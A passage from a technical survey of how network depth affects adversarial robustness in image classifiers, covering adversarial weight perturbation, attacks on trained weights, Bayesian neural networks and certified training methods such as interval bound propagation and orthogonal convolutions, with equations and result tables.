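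The method largely prevents the decline late in training, which explains the 10-point gain for ResNet-18. Unlike cutout, it also raises the peak. Under PGD, the gain at the peak is 0.56 points smaller for WRN-34-10 than for ResNet-18, and the method removes 4.6% of errors instead of 5.5%. The results are averages of five runs with standard deviations below 0.4 points, so the difference between the gains has a standard error of up to 0.36 points and could be due to chance. WRN-34-10 is also much wider than ResNet-18, so even a clear difference would not show an effect of depth.

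The gain depended more on the training method than on the network. On WRN-34-10, the gain under AutoAttack was 3.1 points with either TRADES or MART, about twice the gain with standard adversarial training. On WRN-28-10, it was 2.5 points after pre-training on other data, but only 0.5 when training included extra unlabelled images. This smaller gain would be expected if worst-case weight changes work mainly by reducing overfitting.

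The perturbed training barely changed the weights in ResNet-18's early layers but made those in later layers smaller. This is compatible with the finding that too much capacity in the last stage harms robustness, although a change in the weights doesn't show what caused the gain.

The best value of $\gamma$ may also depend on depth, because each extra layer adds weights that the adversarial change can alter. If each layer's change increased the output by 0.5%, the total increase would be 9% after 18 layers, 18% after 34 and 73% after 110. The published tests of different $\gamma$ values used ResNet-18, where 0.001 to 0.005 worked well. A much deeper network might need a smaller $\gamma$.

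### Attacks on the weights themselves

An attacker who can tamper with a trained network could make the same kind of change deliberately. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) looked for small weight changes that destroy robustness but leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the owner is unlikely to notice.

Their theory covers plain ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers of equal width. It measures robustness by an estimate of the squared distance from an image to the decision boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions, changing every weight by less than $\gamma$ can reduce this measure by at least the fraction

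$$\frac{K}{4A + K}, \qquad K = \gamma^2 (L-1)\,s^2,$$

while the image keeps its correct label. (This leaves out some terms that don't grow with depth.) $A$ limits the squared length of the scores' gradients, and $s$ combines other constants from the theorem's conditions. Halving the robustness measure requires $K = 4A$, and reducing it by 90% requires a $K$ nine times as large, which means about nine times as many layers.

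This shows that harmful changes exist in sufficiently deep networks, but not that they become easier to find as depth grows. The argument also relies on $A$ and $s$ staying fixed as layers are added, which may not hold if gradients grow with depth. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for sufficiently wide networks with a single hidden layer, so the number of weights an attacker can change may matter more than depth.

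In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) analysed how weight changes affect the margin between two classes, and used the result to design a training loss that makes networks less sensitive to such changes.

Yu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Random changes of up to 10% of each weight lowered VGG-19's robust accuracy from 45% to 34%, but ResNet-56's only from 48.5% to 45.5%. The deeper network was less sensitive, as the estimate for shortcuts would suggest, though the two also differ in width. When the researchers searched for harmful changes to VGG-19 within the same 10% limit, robust accuracy fell to 8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 80% to 77%.

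## Bayesian distributions over convolutional weights

A Bayesian neural network also has random weights, but their spread should reflect how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. Several groups have claimed that such networks resist attacks even without adversarial training. A theorem supports this claim in an idealised limit, but the experimental evidence has not held up, and most of it came from small networks.

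### Prior, posterior and prediction

Training starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights that the experimenter chooses before seeing any data. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the probability that the weights give to the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

The result is the posterior, which gives higher probability to weights that fit the data and are not too unlikely under the prior. To classify an image, the network draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predicted probabilities.

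Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest. It uses gradients to move through the space of possible weights, and its samples approach the true posterior if it runs long enough. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts HMC's practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

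Larger networks need variational inference, which picks a simpler family of distributions and searches it for the member $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term is the expected log-likelihood, which is high when weights drawn from $q$ predict the training labels well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior.

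The usual choice for $q$ is the mean-field approximation, which gives every weight its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and treats the weights as independent. Each training step draws $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, with $\epsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian, and adjusts $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by gradient descent. If the prior has standard deviation $s_0$, each weight contributes

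$$\ln\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

to the divergence. The first part grows without limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, which keeps the noise from vanishing as it did with learned noise scales.

### Why deep networks are harder to fit

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) describes variational inference in neural networks as fragile. It needs careful initialisation, well-chosen prior variances and some control over gradient noise. *Improving Bayesian Neural Networks by Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) adds that random draws cause errors in the training updates and sometimes produce poor networks at test time. In deeper networks, this noise can accumulate across more layers.

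The divergence is also a sum over all weights, so it tends to grow as weights are added, while the number of training images stays fixed. A weight whose standard deviation is 10% below the prior's, with the same mean, contributes about 0.01. If all 46 million weights of WRN-34-10 did this on CIFAR-10, the divergence would be about 9.5 per training image. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3 per image, so the objective would be better for a network that stays at the prior and guesses. A common remedy is to multiply the divergence by a factor $\alpha$ below 1, though $q$ then no longer approximates the ordinary posterior.

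Another weakness of the mean-field approximation is that it treats the weights within a convolutional filter as independent, when they are often strongly correlated. A Gaussian that included all the correlations between weights would need about $10^{15}$ parameters for WRN-34-10.

### The case that depth makes simple distributions sufficient

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued in *Liberty or Depth* that this last problem shrinks as networks get deeper. Predictions depend on the distribution over the functions that a network computes, and a deep network can produce a complicated one from independent weights.

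Farquhar and colleagues started with linear layers, which multiply into a single matrix. With two layers, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the product is $\sum_k w^{(2)}_{ak}w^{(1)}_{kb}$. Two entries that share neither a row nor a column have no weights in common, so they are independent. With three layers, every entry depends on the whole middle matrix, and any two entries can be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of independent weights can reproduce the matrix variate Gaussian, a correlated distribution that researchers often use for single layers. They extended part of the argument to networks with piecewise-linear activations, within regions where the network is linear.

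They also proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any posterior distribution over predictions in regression, if it is wide enough. They acknowledged that the required width could be arbitrarily large and that variational inference might not find the solution.

Farquhar and colleagues ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 parameters at every depth. Ignoring correlations between weights caused a large error in shallow networks, but the error fell rapidly with depth. On ImageNet, they compared published results for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training. For ResNet-152, the version without correlations had a clean accuracy of 80.0%, against 79.1% for the version with some correlations. But the version without correlations also had a higher calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 0.057 against 0.028.

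This answers the objection about correlations well, but it doesn't address the noisy gradients or the growing divergence, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as separate problems. Their results also suggest that the benefit of depth mostly ends after two hidden layers, so a 70-layer residual network would gain little more from it than a 16-layer one. The experiments measured accuracy and calibration on ordinary images, not resistance to attacks.

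### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) make the theoretical case for robustness in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They assume that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, the loss does not change along it, so any gradient an attacker could use must point off the manifold, where the training data give no information.

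If a network computes $ax_1 + bx_2$ on two-pixel images whose pixels are always equal, the data determine $a + b$ but not $a - b$. An individual network may have a large $a - b$, which an attacker can exploit by raising one pixel and lowering the other. But under a symmetric Gaussian prior, $a - b$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its posterior average is zero and the gradients in that direction cancel across networks.

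The general proof uses the fact that a Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new image $x$ and the training images $x_i$. If the similarity depends on the dot product, as $g(x \cdot x_i)$, its derivative in a direction $v$ is

$$g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i).$$

When all images lie in a flat subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training image, and the average gradient in that direction is exactly zero. For regression, kernel ridge regression gives the same average prediction without random weights, so the proof does not show that randomness itself protects the network.

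Most of the assumptions fail for a deep residual network.

| Assumption | In a finite deep residual network |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide layers | Fails; WRN-34-10 has 160 to 640 channels in its residual stages |
| Zero loss on the whole data manifold | Fails; training data are limited and the network misclassifies some new images |
| Images form a flat subspace | Fails for photographs; the average of two photographs is usually not a realistic photograph |
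| Independent Gaussian priors | Can hold, because the experimenter chooses the prior |
| Predictions averaged over the exact posterior | Fails; a network this large needs an approximation |

Bortolussi and colleagues expect some cancellation to remain when the manifold is curved or the network is finite, but they do not prove this. They also state that the theorem covers convolutional networks, whose similarity functions can give pixels different weights $c_j$. With these weights, the term $v \cdot x_i$ becomes $\sum_j c_jv_jx_{ij}$, which need not be zero, so the extension to convolutional networks seems to need a further argument.

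Even a gradient of exactly zero at an image doesn't guarantee robustness, because the loss may rise a short distance away, where PGD with a random start begins. In a finite network, the average gradient may also be tiny but not zero, and an attack that uses only its sign can still succeed, as Bortolussi and colleagues point out.

Depth does not appear in the result. Other theories of very wide networks suggest that a deeper network must be much wider to stay close to its infinite-width limit, so adding layers at a fixed width might weaken the cancellation. Bortolussi and colleagues did not test this.

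### Experiments without adversarial training

Bortolussi and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The limits were 0.1 and 0.05, and the attacks averaged gradients over 50 draws. The PGD columns give the share of images on which the attack failed.

| Training | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
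|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

HMC, which approximates the posterior better, gave the larger apparent benefit, as the theorem would suggest. In a synthetic problem, the average off-manifold gradient of one HMC network fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512. But the gradient of an ordinarily trained network fell by a similar factor, from 0.434 to 0.123, so greater width may account for much of the decline.

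Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several positive results, including these. They found implementation errors and reported that the robustness disappeared once they corrected them. They then trained their own networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with four methods, including HMC and mean-field variational inference. None of the networks withstood even fairly simple PGD attacks. Feng and colleagues accept that the theorem about vanishing gradients holds in its limit, so the dispute is about whether real networks come close enough to that limit.

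The success of an attack also depends on what it averages. A Bayesian network averages its predictions before choosing a class, so Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the separate losses. This favours attacks that raise the average loss, which can rise without changing the predicted class. Suppose three draws of the weights each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9. An attack that reduces one draw's probability to 0.0001 raises the average loss to 3.14, but the average probability is 0.6, so the prediction is still correct. An attack that lowers all three to 0.4 causes an error, although the average loss is only 0.92.

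Other claims rest on even weaker attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported that Bayesian networks were much more robust to adversarial examples generated on an ordinary network. They also found that random weights were enough in the final classifier alone, without any in the convolutional layers. This would be convenient in a deep network, since only the last part would need variational inference. However, an attacker who knows the Bayesian network can attack it directly.

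Feng and colleagues also tested whether a Bayesian network could at least flag adversarial examples as uncertain. The network failed at this too, even when the attack was designed only to cause errors, not to keep the network's confidence high.

### Adversarial training with Bayesian weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, didn't rely on Bayesian weights alone, which gave no robustness in their tests. Their method keeps the mean-field objective but replaces each training image with an adversarial version:

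$$\max_{\mu,\sigma}\; \sum_i \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The method doubles the number of parameters because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. Liu and colleagues used the factor $\alpha$ to weaken the divergence for large networks and small datasets. At test time, PGD drew new weights at every step, and the network averaged its predictions over several draws.

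| Dataset and network | Perturbation limit | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% | 14.3 |
| STL-10, smaller network | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 10.2 |
| ImageNet-143, VGG | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% | 16.3 |

STL-10 has 5,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is 8.9/255, slightly above the usual 8/255. Interpolating between the published results gives the baseline about 36% accuracy at 8/255, below the 39.8% that Huang and colleagues measured for VGG-11 under the stronger AutoAttack. A better-trained baseline would probably have reduced the gain.

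Liu and colleagues argued that the noise from separate weight draws would cancel over many PGD steps, and found that accuracy barely changed with up to 1,000 steps. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) tested this argument on STL-10 by averaging gradients over several draws at each step. He also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network and trained a version of Adv-BNN against the averaged attack.

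| Network | Clean accuracy | 0.035, one draw per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Retuning the baseline reduced the gain at the smaller limit from 10.2 to 7.0 points, and averaging the gradients turned it into a loss of 0.3 points. The version trained with averaged gradients beat the ordinary network by 0.6 points at 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. Zimmermann thought these differences might come from the choice of training settings. The original Adv-BNN still had a clean accuracy 6 points higher than the retuned baseline.

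Problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, so the larger gains on VGG remain unconfirmed. His attack still averaged the separate losses, and an attack using the loss of the average prediction might lower the Bayesian scores further. Feng and colleagues focused on claims of inherent robustness, so their negative results don't settle whether Bayesian weights add anything to adversarial training.

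### Limiting the spread and size of the weights

Spectral expectation bound regularisation takes a different approach. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, penalise the expected spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the matrix's Lipschitz constant. Estimating this directly needs many draws and many matrix multiplications, so they penalise an upper bound instead. For a matrix $W$ with means $M$ and standard deviations $A$,

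$$\mathbb{E}\|W\|_2 \le \|M\|_2 + c\Big(\max_i\|A_{i,:}\| + \max_j\|A_{:,j}\| + \mathbb{E}\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}|\Big),$$

where $G$ is random noise with the same standard deviations and $c$ is a constant, which the training loss leaves out. The first term limits the average weights. The others limit their spread, through the largest row, the largest column and the largest single fluctuation. Using the bound cut the time for one pass through the training data from 1,655 to 411 seconds.

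The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for Bayesian convolutional networks, with the largest deviation over three runs.

| Dataset and training | Perturbation limit | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean images | 0.08 | 36.5 ± 5.9% | 49.2 ± 10.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean images | 0.06 | 15.0 ± 2.0% | 20.9 ± 4.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.2 | 26.2 ± 4.4% | 30.1 ± 3.9% |

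The largest gain is 12.7 points, but results varied almost as much between runs. With adversarial training, the gain of 3.9 points is within the range of individual runs, and at a limit of 0.04 the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Feng and colleagues repeated the evaluation with both the original attack settings and standard ones, and found no significant gain.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a single linear layer, one training step with the penalty leaves the output no more uncertain, and often less uncertain, than a step without it. They see this as another reason for robustness. Under the vanishing-gradient theory, less uncertainty should reduce robustness, because gradients cancel only when the networks disagree off the data manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues found that posteriors with a smaller spread had larger off-manifold gradients. If the penalty does help, smaller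 average weights are a more likely reason than less uncertainty.

Batch normalisation would let training lower this penalty in a deep residual network without changing the network's predictions, as it would with Shen and colleagues' Min-Max penalty.

### Statistical guarantees on small networks

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has an adversarial example near a given image. Each draw is an ordinary network with fixed weights, so they could check it with existing tools and count how many draws failed. To estimate the probability within $\theta$, with a chance of error of at most $\gamma$, a sufficient number of draws is

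$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

They set both values to 0.075, which gives 292 draws per image. With a tighter formula, fewer than 200 are enough when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

Their convolutional network distinguished two kinds of traffic sign. It had one layer of 25 filters, a fully connected layer of 256 units and about 4.3 million parameters. That many parameters is well above the limit that Feng and colleagues give for HMC, so the HMC samples may be a poor approximation to the posterior. HMC gave the most robust networks in all the traffic-sign tests, though in some cases they were less accurate than those from variational inference or dropout. Networks with dropout behaved almost as if their weights were fixed.

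Cardelli and colleagues checked each draw of the convolutional network with gradient attacks rather than a proof, so the guarantee covers the error from using a limited number of draws but not adversarial examples that the attacks missed. They used formal verification on a fully connected network with 512 hidden units, and only for perturbations to a small part of each digit.

Their measure also differs from robust accuracy because the attacker can choose a new perturbation for every draw. A Bayesian network could score badly on it even if no single perturbation fooled the average prediction, the situation the vanishing-gradient theorem describes. Some of the same researchers later built robustness guarantees into training in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021).

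### The missing comparison across depths

None of these studies compares one Bayesian defence at several depths under attack in a controlled way. Farquhar and colleagues studied residual networks with 18 and 152 layers but didn't attack them. The studies that included attacks didn't vary depth systematically. Jeddi and colleagues listed Bayesian scores for three depths, but these can't be used for the comparison because they probably contain a copying error.

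*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound on the error of Bayesian networks on new data. The bound requires limits on the spectral norms of the sampled weights, and these limits must rise logarithmically with depth because more layers give more chances for one to exceed its limit. Such slow growth is encouraging for deep Bayesian networks, but the bound applies to ordinary images, not adversarial ones.

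A depth series would also need $\alpha$ to be chosen separately for each network. WRN-70-10 has about six times as many weights as WRN-16-10, so the same $\alpha$ would give the divergence from the prior much more influence in the deeper network.

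## Provable bounds in deep networks

Stronger attacks erased many of the reported gains from random and Bayesian weights, but they can't overturn a proof of robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any adversarial example within the perturbation limit. A proof method can fail even when no such example exists, so certified accuracy may be lower than the network's true robust accuracy.

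The provable lower bound on robust accuracy is usually far too low for networks trained without proofs in mind. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, the network withstood attacks on 72.4% of test images. Yet a leading verification program couldn't certify any of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each. Certified training therefore aims for networks that are easier to prove robust. Because certified accuracy is close to zero without this training, the certified accuracy of a network trained this way is roughly the gain from the training.

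### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a range for every activation through the network. It starts with the range that the perturbation limit allows for each colour value and stores each range as a centre $c$ and a radius $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the output, IBP computes the highest possible value of each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If all these values are below zero, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction.

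The method is fast, but it treats activations as if they could vary independently. Consider a layer that computes

$$(x, y) \mapsto \Big(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

Applying this layer twice returns $(x, y)$, so ten such layers compute the identity. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ can each vary by $r$. After one layer, each output can vary by $\sqrt2\,r$, and IBP computes this bound exactly. At the next layer, IBP combines the two largest deviations and gives a bound of $2r$ for the first output, although that output is $x$, which can vary only by $r$. The two deviations can't both be at their largest, because $x+y$ deviates most when $x$ and $y$ change by $r$ in the same direction, which leaves $x-y$ unchanged.

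Every layer multiplies the radius by $\sqrt2$, so ten layers multiply it by 32. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the final radius is 256/255, which is more than the full range from black to white. The IBP bounds are then too wide to be useful, even though the network leaves the image unchanged.

Shortcuts don't solve this problem. If a residual branch computes $-x/2$ and the input has radius $r$, the block's output is $x/2$, which has a true radius of $0.5r$. IBP adds the shortcut's radius, $r$, to the branch's, $0.5r$, and gets $1.5r$.

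### Tightness and the cost of training

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this looseness with a ratio they called tightness. It divides the radius of the smallest correct range by the radius from IBP. For each output of a linear network with $L$ layers, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,r}{\big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,r}.$$

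Positive and negative terms can cancel in the numerator before the absolute value is taken, but not in the denominator. Exact intervals have a tightness of 1, and the ten-layer example has a tightness of 1/32. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a smaller starting variance doesn't make the intervals tighter.

For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and $d$ hidden units, the tightness (the ratio of the expected radii) is about $\sqrt{\pi/2d}$, or 0.056 for 500 units. With $L$ layers at least this wide, it is at most $0.056^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. For ten layers this bound is $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the intervals are on average at least 1.8 million times too wide. Doubling the width multiplies the two-layer value by only 0.71, while adding two layers multiplies the bound by 0.056. Mao and colleagues also found that tightness in untrained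 ReLU networks fell exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

Training can remove most of this looseness. IBP training calculates the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow, which favours weights whose contributions don't cancel. For two linear layers, the intervals are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. After two layers in the example, the two paths from $x$ to the second output contribute ½ and −½, and IBP adds their absolute values to get 1 instead of 0.

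This condition severely restricts what the network can compute. If none of the weights or their combined effects is zero, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ overall signs are free in a two-layer network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. For $d = 100$, that is 199 out of 10,000. Every output then responds to the same pattern of positive and negative inputs, or to its exact opposite, but a classifier normally needs to recognise many different patterns.

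The table shows the cost for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with the limit applied to each colour value.

| Training | Limit | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
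| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP-R is mainly adversarial training, with intervals as a weak penalty. SABR passes a small box around an adversarial example through the network instead of the whole range of allowed images. (Mao and colleagues took the IBP-R accuracies from earlier work.)

At 2/255, the networks with looser intervals had higher certified accuracy. This is possible because IBP was used only in training, while a slower verifier, which splits the problem into cases, produced the final proofs. At 8/255, the verifier relied more on tight intervals, and the two methods with nearly exact intervals had certified accuracy about 3 points higher than IBP-R.

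### Certified training of residual networks

Deep networks make IBP training difficult from the first step. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, warned that in networks such as ResNet-18 the bounds could grow so large that they overflowed before the program computed the loss. When they trained an 18-layer network with four shortcuts using the usual interval method, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

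Training worked when it started with random points near each image and gradually enlarged each point into a box. The same network then reached 28.5% clean accuracy and 20.5% certified accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 per value.

Mirman and colleagues also used a more precise bound, a hybrid zonotope, which records how activations depend on one another. In the two-variable example, $x$ would become $x_0 + re_1$ and $y$ would become $y_0 + re_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ lie between −1 and 1. After two layers, the $e_2$ terms in the first output cancel, leaving $x_0 + re_1$, so its range is exact.

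Keeping one coefficient per error term for every activation would take too much memory in a deep network. Mirman and colleagues therefore added "abstract layers", which create a limited number of shared terms at some points and merge them at others. These layers change the bounds but not the network's predictions. On a 12-layer residual network, one arrangement raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% but made training take about 1.7 times as long.

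Their best results for each network, at a limit of 8/255 per value, were as follows.

| Network | Layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 12 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 18 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 99 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

Certified training of a 99-layer network was an advance in 2020, but the extra layers brought no visible benefit. A plain convolutional network with six ReLU layers had a certified accuracy of 27.2%, higher than any network in the table. These comparisons don't isolate depth, because the training methods differed. Mirman and colleagues also checked DenseNet-100 only with plain intervals, so zonotopes might have certified more of its images.

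The number of layers may also overstate these networks' effective depth. Mirman and colleagues suggested that ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 could first learn a small, provable network along their shortcuts, then use the longer paths only where doing so did little harm to the bounds. A larger residual network without such short routes from input to output reached only 3.0% certified accuracy, although they stopped its training after 100 epochs.

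### Depth and width after interval training

In a more controlled experiment, Mao and colleagues used IBP to train plain convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255 per value. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. More layers should make the training data easier to fit, so the fall suggests that the bounds limited the fit. The tightness of the bounds fell up to 7 layers and then rose, which Mao and colleagues interpreted as stronger regularisation, with training tightening the bounds more in the deeper networks and leaving less freedom to fit the images. The peak might be at another depth for test images or with a better verifier.

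By contrast, making a seven-layer network up to 16 times as wide steadily raised the same measure, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width increased certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.9% to 56.2% with IBP, from 60.9% to 62.0% with IBP-R and from 62.8% to 63.3% with SABR. At 8/255, certified accuracy with plain IBP fell slightly, from 34.2% to 34.0%, although Mao and colleagues state that extra width helped in every setting.

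Better tuning can matter more than width. In their CTBENCH benchmark, Mao, Balauca and Vechev corrected the handling of batch normalisation, retuned every method and used the same verifier throughout. This raised plain IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from the published 52.9% to 56.0%. The table gives their results for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, again with limits per value.

| Training | 2/255, clean | 2/255, certified | 8/255, clean | 8/255, certified |
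|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 74.4% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |

TAPS uses intervals in the early layers and PGD in the remaining ones, so the intervals grow through fewer layers. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. At 2/255, relaxing the intervals in these ways raised certified accuracy by up to 8.4 points. At 8/255, it raised certified accuracy by 0.1 points and clean accuracy by up to 5.8 points.

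The benchmark also found that the networks with the loosest intervals had the highest certified accuracy at small limits, but the relation was unclear at large limits. Its main comparison used the same seven-layer network throughout, so it doesn't show whether the newer methods would tolerate more layers than IBP does.

### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of one

In the ten-layer example, IBP overestimates the change 32-fold, but the Lipschitz product bound is exact. Each layer only rotates and reflects the plane, so it preserves the Euclidean length of every change. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and so is the product of all ten constants.

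If a whole network has a constant of 1, its output gives a certificate directly. A perturbation $\delta$ can move the list of class scores by at most $\|\delta\|$, and the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$. The prediction is therefore safe whenever

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one. The usual limit in these experiments is a Euclidean length of 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a gap of about 0.2. The number of layers doesn't appear in the condition.

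Networks can still train poorly when every layer's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, because the layers can shrink the gradient on its way back to the first layer, as can happen in deep plain networks under adversarial training. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector in both the forward and backward passes. The networks also replace ReLU with MaxMin, an activation function that takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and then the smaller. MaxMin only reorders values, so it also preserves the gradient's length.

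Making a convolution orthogonal is harder than making a matrix orthogonal. The matrix $J$ that maps the whole input grid to the whole output grid must be orthogonal, and it is much larger than the matrix of filter weights. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that making the filter weight matrix orthogonal is not enough, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and use the same input values.

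Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, found a way to meet this condition without writing out the large matrix. They take an ordinary filter and subtract a copy of it, flipped in both directions and with its input and output channels exchanged. For the resulting filter, $J^T = -J$. The matrix exponential of any such $J$ is orthogonal, because

$$(e^J)^T e^J = e^{-J}e^{J} = I.$$

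In two dimensions, for instance, a matrix with 0 on the diagonal and $-\theta$ and $\theta$ off it has an exponential that rotates the plane by the angle $\theta$. For a convolution, Singla and Feizi apply the exponential as a series,

$$e^J X = X + JX + \frac{J^2X}{2!} + \frac{J^3X}{3!} + \dots,$$

in which each new term needs only one more ordinary convolution. They use 6 terms in training and 12 in testing. With 12 terms, the error per layer is at most $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is negligible even over 40 layers.

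### Certified accuracy from 5 to 40 layers

Singla and Feizi trained plain networks with 5 to 40 convolutional layers and compared their method, SOC, with an earlier orthogonal convolution called BCOP. The table gives certified accuracy for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 36/255.

| Layers | SOC, CIFAR-10 | BCOP, CIFAR-10 | SOC, CIFAR-100 | BCOP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.2% | 58.0% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
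| 10 | 60.8% | 58.5% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 57.4% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 61.9% | 52.1% | 29.2% | 22.5% |
| 25 | 60.2% | 49.9% | 28.6% | 16.3% |
| 30 | 59.0% | 43.4% | 28.7% | 14.0% |
| 35 | 58.4% | 41.7% | 28.3% | 10.3% |
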